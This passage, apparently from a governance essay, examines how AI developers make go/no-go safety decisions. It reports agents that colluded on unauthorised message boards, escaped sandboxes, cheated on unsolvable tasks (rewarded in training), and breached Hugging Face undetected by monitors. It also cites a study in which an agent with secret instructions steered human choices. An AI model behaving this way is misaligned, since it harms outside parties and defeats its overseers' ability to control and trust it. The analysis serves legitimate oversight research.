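OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

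If Heron were OpenAI's model, staff would first run automated tests and compare the results with levels set in advance. They would put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observation that affects how to read them. The report would go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group could conclude that Heron has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work by outside experts.

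If Heron has crossed one, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger protections.

The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse the decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. OpenAI has said the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment for o1, an earlier model.

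| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What OpenAI records | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Testing staff | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership or the board | Capabilities Report and the group's reasons | Test results for major releases |
| Should OpenAI release it? | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board | Safeguards Report and the group's reasons | Reasons for the decision, and safeguards for models above High |
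| Should the framework change? | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board | A list of changes | The new version |

This arrangement formally follows Fama and Jensen's advice to separate proposing from approving. But leadership appoints every member of the Safety Advisory Group for a one-year term, so a member who often advises delay could be replaced within a year. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

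OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary. It does not promise to record why leadership rejected the group's advice. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, partly fills this gap. It commits the company to a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Later readers can use those conditions to judge when to reopen the decision. Neither document requires a list of who objected.

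The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The newer one covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A model that could help someone kill 200 people would meet the newer threshold but not the older one.

Most early decisions about Heron would get less attention than its release. The *Preparedness Framework* covers an AI agent used only inside the company if the agent substantially advances what AI can do. It covers a half-trained model only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. The engineer's odd hacking result would reach the Safety Advisory Group if OpenAI had chosen to assess that saved copy of the model and someone considered the result noteworthy.

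### Reviews before release

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The first was that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second was that there were early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

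The new rules put more weight on decisions made before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument about how much risk an activity carries. Aviation and nuclear power already use these. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

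By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into stages, which *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. Researchers keep a model in closed test environments while they develop it. When the company starts using the model internally, staff test its behaviour and watch it closely. The company adds further protections against misuse when it releases the model to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

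This should keep a model like Heron from going into internal use without anyone deciding that it should. But the conclusions of a review are only permitted, not required, to go to the Safety Advisory Group. If they don't, the people nearest the project could make the final decisions about its early stages.

A company can also reorganise the people its rules depend on. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which is a weak source because it is a machine-written summary of news reports. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it.

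### Anthropic's chain and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model must have once it crosses each one. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy. Under the version in force during 2025, the chief executive and this officer decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

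The officer therefore had more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group, whose advice the chief executive can reject alone. Anthropic gave the post to two co-founders in turn, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan. A co-founder may find it easier than an employee to say no to the chief executive, but is also likely to share the chief executive's assumptions about which risks are worth taking.

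Anthropic's 2025 policy included a promise to pause development if safeguards fell short. The company dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may achieve little. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a company could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. If it is also the most careful company, the world could be worse off.

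However, a promise that depends on competitors is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when managers are most tempted to cut corners. If several developers adopt the same condition, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, so none has to stop. The condition also makes the company harder to check, because outsiders could see whether Anthropic had paused but will struggle to judge whether its lead was "significant".

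OpenAI's framework has a similar but milder clause. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### Other developers' promises to stop

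In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that first proposed such policies in 2023, compared the 12 that existed in March 2025. Eight included conditions for halting a release, and seven included conditions for halting development. The table shows five developers' policies that year, including OpenAI's April revision and Anthropic's policy before version 3.

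| Developer | What triggers action | Who decides | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds | Chief executive or designee | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; no further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Halt release or development if safeguards are inadequate |
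| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse and for deception by the model | Internal company councils | Conditions for halting both release and development |
| Meta | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Senior leaders, after staff review | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be reduced |
| xAI (draft) | Scores on published tests | No oversight arrangements in the draft | None |

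xAI relied on numbers more than most. It described tests that "could be used" to measure whether its model Grok would help with weapons of mass destruction. A score is easy to check, but the draft contained no commitment about what the company would do after a bad one.

### What the December 2025 scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the same 12 developers' frameworks in December 2025. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria include named owners of each risk and a set procedure for go/no-go decisions. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested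 improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion. This was 54 per cent, three times the median.

The gap was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75 per cent and the median 20. This suggests that the obstacle is not technical, since any company can write down who decides whether to release a model like Heron, even if nobody yet knows how to measure some of its risks. Most had not done so clearly. The researchers often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto, and companies tended to use phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as a pause.

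One criterion was having an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent each for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own staff check independently whether colleagues follow the rules.

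The scores rate companies' written policies, not their safety. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company whose staff ignore its detailed procedure could outscore one with careful habits and a short document. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also lead author of the proposal that supplied the benchmark, so the scores partly measure agreement with his view of good risk management. The scores also become outdated quickly, since Anthropic's top score is for a policy that it replaced two months later.

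In the study, most companies scored close to zero on finding hazards that nobody had thought of, and all scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. Rules that don't provide for finding unforeseen hazards can miss something like the engineer's odd result. If a committee has never agreed how much risk is too much, it has to decide while a launch is waiting.

### A four-part test, applied to Astra

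Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to say publicly who can stop a dangerous system and who is accountable for letting it proceed. To prevent general statements of support, they require every answer to include four things: an identifiable owner who is a person, not a committee or job title; a date; a number that someone else can measure; and a stop that the company has used or has tested with independent observers. They also want companies that have never stopped anything to say so.

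OpenAI's decision about Astra is a useful example because the company published it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for hacking. This means it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI announced the conclusion on 1 September 2026 as something that "we now believe", which does not make clear who was responsible for it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and its chair settles any disagreement, but the framework does not name the chair. A reader can therefore work out which office was responsible, but not which person.

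The numbers OpenAI has supplied measure effort. Constantin reported that its new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, which makes the company's concern more believable. Rosenbacke and colleagues care most about how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The overhead doesn't measure that, because it would be the same whether the Safety Advisory Group had argued at length or agreed quickly.

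OpenAI does best on stopping work for safety reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened safeguards. After an incident on 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November statement. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a figure that an outside observer could test.

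By this standard, the Astra decision has a date and a stop, but its number is the wrong kind and it has no named owner. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reject it, because they treat an answer missing any of the four parts as no answer. That is harsh, since OpenAI was not responding to their questions, which they published a month later. Calling Astra Critical was also the cautious choice because it obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, and a named owner matters more when a company decides that a model is safe enough.

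### Committees and named individuals

There are good reasons to give such decisions to a committee. Judging Heron takes knowledge of biology, hacking, forecasting and the company's own safeguards, and few people have all of it. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group exists to bring different perspectives to the evidence. A chief executive may also find it harder to pressure seven people than one. Thiokol's senior executive pressured one person when he told the head of engineering to think like a manager.

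Each member of a committee can assume that someone else has checked a worrying result, and after an accident it can turn out that nobody made the decision, even though everyone was present. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each decision.

Naming an owner creates other dangers. The company may choose a scapegoat who was too junior to refuse. Or the owner may protect herself by approving nothing difficult, which Rosenbacke and colleagues compare to a surgeon keeping his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would check whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated what was uncertain, replied to warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. An owner who did all this would have a defence even if the decision turned out badly.

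That defence depends on a decision record written in advance. The proposed record states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff later add what happened. An outside supervisor reads the full record, while the public sees a summary that names the decision's owner but not the challengers, so that a junior employee can object without being punished. The challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay does not depend on it.

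The record would also cover earlier choices, including which incidents staff classed as minor. If the engineer at Heron's developer labelled her odd result a software bug, that decision would be recorded, and someone might question it. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that one release may involve hundreds of decisions, and staff who must document them all may start filling in forms without thinking.

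A company can also combine the two by letting many people object and requiring one person's approval. *Who Can Say No?* describes a rocket launch in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. OpenAI has a single decision-maker, though the public may not know whether that is the chief executive or someone he designated. Individual members of its Safety Advisory Group can't hold a launch.

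### Passing decisions to AI agents

Developers wrote all these rules on the assumption that a person decides. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how far developers have begun to delegate to AI agents instead. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It divides the delegation into carrying out research work, reviewing that work, and making decisions.

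Execution has shifted furthest from people to AI systems. By November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Review is also shifting to AI systems, which now do the first check on most of the agents' activity, while people read a small selection.

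Decision-making has moved least from people to AI. Pistillo and colleagues split it into direction-setting (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong). People still set the broad direction, and chief executives, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees still make the go/no-go decisions, most likely because execution is easier to check. An engineer can run a program and see whether it works, but a decision to release a model may look sound for months before anyone learns that it was a mistake. Companies' written rules also assign these decisions to particular officers, who would have to agree to give them up.

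Time pressure works against rules that reserve decisions for people. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. In an invented example, a research project takes 100 days, including 10 that people spend on decisions. If agents do the other 90 days' work in 3, the project takes 13 days and runs almost eight times as fast, but human decisions now take up more than three-quarters of the time. If agents also cut the decisions from 10 days to 1, the project takes 4 days and runs 25 times as fast. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person.

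The most quoted figure about this shift comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. The company found no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

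Anthropic's own figure of 26 per cent shows that many smaller choices, such as how to run an experiment, have passed to Claude. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take it to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The definition does not support that, because a person still approves the output, and they say themselves that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control. Because the figure is an average, agents could still lead every task in a particular line of research.

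Human approval can become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people it advised chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Aghion and Tirole's formula suggests why this might get worse even if the rules stay the same. If the agents have a 90 per cent chance of knowing the right answer, and the chief executive's chance falls from 20 to 10 per cent because the research has become harder to follow, the agents' real authority rises from 72 to 81 per cent.

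Pistillo and colleagues propose that each company publish a list of the decisions it reserves for people. Their proposed list includes approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening oversight of AI agents, and delaying or pausing development on safety grounds. Companies would also report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. To check that approvers were thinking for themselves, companies would submit deliberately flawed proposals and report how many the approvers rejected. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which.

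The list would cover most of the decisions Heron's developer has to make, but probably not how to classify an odd test result. An agent could call the result a software bug, and the people who later approved the release would never learn that this was open to question.

The proposal also treats shutting down an agent or a training run as a decision that companies might reserve for people. That could delay shutdowns, which should be quick. A company could instead follow the flight-deck rule and let an automated system halt a run, but require a person to restart it.

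### Thresholds, evidence and judgement

Frameworks also differ in what they require people to do when they do not know whether a model is safe. Under a fixed rule in the first version of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, the company could release a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. A company with that rule resembles Hofstede's well-oiled machine, since nobody has to admit to being unsure once the model has a score.

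OpenAI abandoned the rule in 2025. It had produced the score by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it came to see as flawed. Under the second version, the Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, then assesses whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This approach better reflects how little a single score can show, but it also gives the group much more freedom. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better but objected that it is not much of a commitment, because it generally does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Microsoft defended this kind of judgement in its own framework, arguing that descriptive thresholds give it flexibility while the science is young.

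A third approach is to require evidence of safety, which changes who has to prove what. A safety case would have required Challenger's managers to show that the cold was safe, rather than requiring the engineers to prove it was dangerous. OpenAI now applies something similar to its thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that rule, the engineer's puzzling result would count against Heron until somebody explained it, whereas a fixed threshold would let the model through on either score.

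The *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt to development when a model reaches the Critical threshold, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that threshold. Although the threshold was fixed, the company's leaders would still decide which safeguards were enough to continue development beyond it.

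Anthropic's new condition for pausing requires yet another kind of judgement, because the company's managers have to estimate its lead over competitors. They know much less about a rival's unreleased models than about their own.

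## How safety decisions were made in practice

AI developers' written rules focus on releases. The problem that led to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 began two months earlier, during training. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The people best placed to stop the problem early were on-call engineers, who ranked far below the chief executive and the board.

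### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models and testing how well its models could hack. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what a program can reach. For the hacking tests, it also switched off some safeguards to learn what the models could do without them. OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart from one another and off the open internet.

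OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how both restrictions failed. On 12 May an agent left a note on a shared internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents left notes, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times.

| Date | What people saw | Who saw it | What happened next |
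|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | An internal team | Training continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious network scanning, traced to a hacking test that was using the message board | On-call response staff | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken control of the software service | Incident responders and their leaders | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
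| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Security staff | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI identifies the witnesses in May only as "an internal team". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The researchers gave these accounts in July and August, after the attack, so they do not establish how many researchers had noticed the behaviour at the time.

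### The advice of 27 June

The responders on 27 June knew which test the scanning came from. They also knew that the agents were using the software service to leave messages and to reach other systems. Their advice that the test need not stop was in effect a go/no-go decision, made two weeks before agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the on-call staff had real authority over the test that day, regardless of who had formal authority.

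OpenAI's technical report gives the advice without the reasons for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. The reasons matter because each possible explanation calls for a different remedy. The responders may have judged that the agents could not get any further, which would be a technical mistake. They may have seen hacking as the natural result of a hacking test, which would be a shared assumption of the kind Schein described. Or they may have thought that stopping another team's experiment was not their decision, in which case OpenAI needed to tell them that it was.

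The second explanation is easy to believe. When a company has asked its agents to break into software, a security alarm about them probing the network looks like a sign that the test is working. As with the odd result in Heron's hacking test, whoever labels the event first also decides how much attention everyone else gives it.

### What the leaders did not know on 5 July

Eight days later, the agents' heavy use of the software service crashed it. Responders found an unauthorised user with lasting access and other signs that someone had gained administrator privileges. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. It reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July and restarted the hacking tests the next day.

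According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this point that the message board existed, or understand how significant it was that agents were communicating. On-call staff had traced the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it in May, but this information did not reach the people who decided whether the tests could restart.

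The leaders did not know about the agents' message board, so they treated the episode as a security fault. They closed the flaws they had found, and wiped the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. By the early hours of 8 July agents had got back onto the internet, and later that day they set up a new board. Had the leaders known about the first board, they would have had reason to ask why agents that were supposed to be working alone were cooperating, which rebuilding the software would not have explained.

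The decision to restart was also safety-critical, and OpenAI made it within about two days of the alarm. The company has since promised to clarify who approves restoring an activity after such an incident, which suggests that this had not been clear enough. The promise appears in a list of "decision rights" that also covers pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems and notifying outsiders.

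Both explanations of the Challenger disaster fit part of this history. The leaders on 5 July lacked facts that people below them had, which is also what the Rogers Commission found about NASA's senior officials. The staff on 27 June had the facts and accepted them. That looks more like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, although one decision does not prove that a habit had formed.

### Evidence that nobody had read

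Some of the warning signs were in OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Some of those tasks may have no solution. When agents could not solve them, they looked for ways to cheat, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198. Anyone who had listed the unsolved tasks before July could have seen that OpenAI was asking persistent agents to do things that might be impossible, though predicting the consequences would have taken some foresight.

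OpenAI also searched its old training records after the attack. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have taught the model to cheat.

The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged worrying behaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using behaviour it found in this incident. The estimate also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that people received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test go on.

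### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement about the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

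On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials inside its network. Investigators traced this to an outside account where agents had stored files, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the same credentials because an intruder had taken them. The two companies had been investigating the same attack separately. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff first saw an agent use a message board.

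Stopping the model completely took longer. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models was shut down. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had missed.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter public account on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the public account that they "should have". "Could have" describes what is easy to see in hindsight, but by writing "should have", OpenAI conceded that staff fell short of a standard that already applied. It also acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehaviour had contributed to the incident.

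Its new rules require responders to pause the activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that engineers could not meet at Thiokol and during Columbia's flight. The new rule would have required a pause on 27 June, because the responders had found the cause of the alarm and so could not have called it false.

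That holds only if the system had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that trigger escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a list moves the judgement from the engineer who receives the alarm to whoever writes the list, who has more time to think but has to guess what will go wrong. If a behaviour is not on the list, a tired person on call will still have to decide how serious it is.

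OpenAI also tied its monitoring to a model's abilities, whether or not it plans to release the model. Monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. This rule would have covered the July tests, which included GPT-5.6 Sol. The Safety Advisory Group and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the investigation and these remedies. In the published account, they became involved after the attack, when others had already made the early decisions.

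### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

The terms of the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, not the decisions of staff. They excluded the sighting in May and any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. METR therefore could not judge whether the advice of 27 June was reasonable when staff gave it. As a result, the public cannot read what engineers wrote when they decided to let the test continue, although the agents' reasoning about whether to join the attack is available.

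OpenAI may have fuller records of its staff's decisions and reasoning than it has published. Its outside lawyers took part in the response, and CrowdStrike, the security company that helped to investigate, was among the experts retained to assist them. Companies often arrange inquiries this way, which can allow them to keep the findings confidential.

Press accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is closer to the evidence in concluding that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents operated for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing", which is too generous to OpenAI given what its staff saw in May and June.

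### Misaligned agents or corporate misconduct

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, made the incident the subject of its first brief in September. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are improving more slowly than models' abilities. The panel is more worried that current training methods may give agents goals that nobody intended, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

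Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had focused on the wrong party. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, taking harmful shortcuts because the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits. They would rather ask who built and deployed the system, what incentives those people had to skimp on security, and whether they should be liable for the damage.

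They are right to insist on the human choices when the question is who decides. People advised against stopping the test and people restarted it, whatever was happening inside the model. The panel's brief partly acknowledges this by attributing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. But holding the company as a whole responsible does not explain why one group of employees knew about the message board while another group, with more power to act, did not.

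Liability might have given senior managers a reason to ask more questions on 5 July, but it might also have made staff warier of putting warnings in writing, for fear that a court would read them. The panel noted that courts would have trouble deciding what counts as reasonable care with advanced AI. To judge the advice of 27 June, for example, a court would need to know what the responders understood about the agents' abilities, and the published account does not include that reasoning.

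### OpenAI moves its safety group into research

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in the same month as the attack. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 and held senior safety roles, left the company. Saachi Jain, who had managed safety work before, replaced him on an interim basis. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reporting on a memo to employees, wrote that the safety department would report to Mia Glaese, whom OpenAI had made vice-president of research and safety.

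Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier, in basic model development and product design as well as in launch decisions. The Hugging Face incident lends his argument some support. The message board first appeared during training in May, long before any launch review, and safety specialists who worked on that training every day might have recognised what it meant. A separate department that sees a model only when it is nearly finished will find it harder to change anything.

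The case for making safety staff independent rests on who can overrule whom. If they report to an executive who is also responsible for research, she has to weigh their objections against her own department's progress, and she influences their pay and promotion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority because of the same concern.

Suppose that an independent safety team notices half of the serious problems in a company's models and presses its objection in 90 per cent of those cases, so that it acts on 45 per cent of all serious problems. A team inside the research department notices 80 per cent, but it likes its colleagues and depends on their goodwill, so it presses its objection only half the time and acts on 40 per cent. With these invented figures, the merger makes the company safer only if the embedded team presses its objection in more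 than about 56 per cent of the cases it notices. Chen's argument is about how much the team notices and his critics' is about how often it objects, but neither side has published figures for the rate its argument depends on.

### The disputed end of the preparedness team

In August a second dispute arose over a smaller group, the preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to prevent it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people in charge of biological risks and hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

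The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The OECD summary, which describes the team as dissolved, therefore gives only one side of the dispute.

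Both sides describe separate leaders for separate dangers, but disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. According to Yeniçağ, OpenAI also kept the post of Head of Preparedness in July, although this does not show how many people the holder can direct.

Constantin's main objection was that no single team now had the whole picture. That would have mattered in July, because the Hugging Face incident involved both hacking and agents that disregarded the limits of their task and cooperated without permission. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that such behaviour does not fit neatly into existing categories and can require several specialist teams. Jain could combine their findings, since all the leaders report to her. To serve the old team's purpose, she would need time to do this and a way to take a combined warning to the Safety Advisory Group even if her own superior disagreed.

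Leaders decided on both changes, and outsiders know about them from a leaked memo, a newspaper report and a denial. The memo, as reported, gives Chen's reasons. A decision record would also include any objections from the safety staff being moved and state what evidence would persuade OpenAI to reverse the change. Without this information, anyone assessing the merger in a year will have little to compare the results with.

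Culture is only one possible reason for the reorganisation. OpenAI needed a new head of safety anyway because Heidecke had left. Constantin reported that the company described the change to the preparedness team as streamlining before a stock market listing, when companies commonly simplify their management. A reorganisation meant to bring safety staff closer to researchers can produce the same reporting lines as one meant to remove a layer of managers.

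### Two models held back

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the company's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates makes this kind of decision, and the foundation's safety committee can also impose it. Withholding a model is easier to carry out than the decision OpenAI faced on 20 July, because no one has to track down running copies of a model that customers have never had, and the model stays unreleased if no one reaches a decision.

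It is hard to tell from a delay alone who wanted it. In June, for example, the White House told OpenAI not to release an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to the public yet, according to press reports summarised in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, reportedly made the decision over hacking concerns. Anthropic's model Fable had been blocked over the same concerns earlier that month. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" at first.

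OpenAI launched late because the government had instructed it to, though an outsider who saw only the delay might have credited the company's caution. Altman told the government that the arrangement was not his preferred long-term model. Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had not defined what made a model safe to release. The company's and the state's written rules were both incomplete, and officials relied on judgement to decide.

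The causes of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra are similarly hard to separate. The decision came in the same month as the incident that led the company to halt training for 11 days. Launching a new model would have been hard to defend while OpenAI considered it too risky to continue training others. Publicity from the summer's attack had also made a second accident potentially more damaging. Stronger evidence for the role of culture would be a Safety Advisory Group recommendation that predated these pressures, along with some sign that the company's leaders had meant to launch until they read it.

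### Anthropic's suspensions

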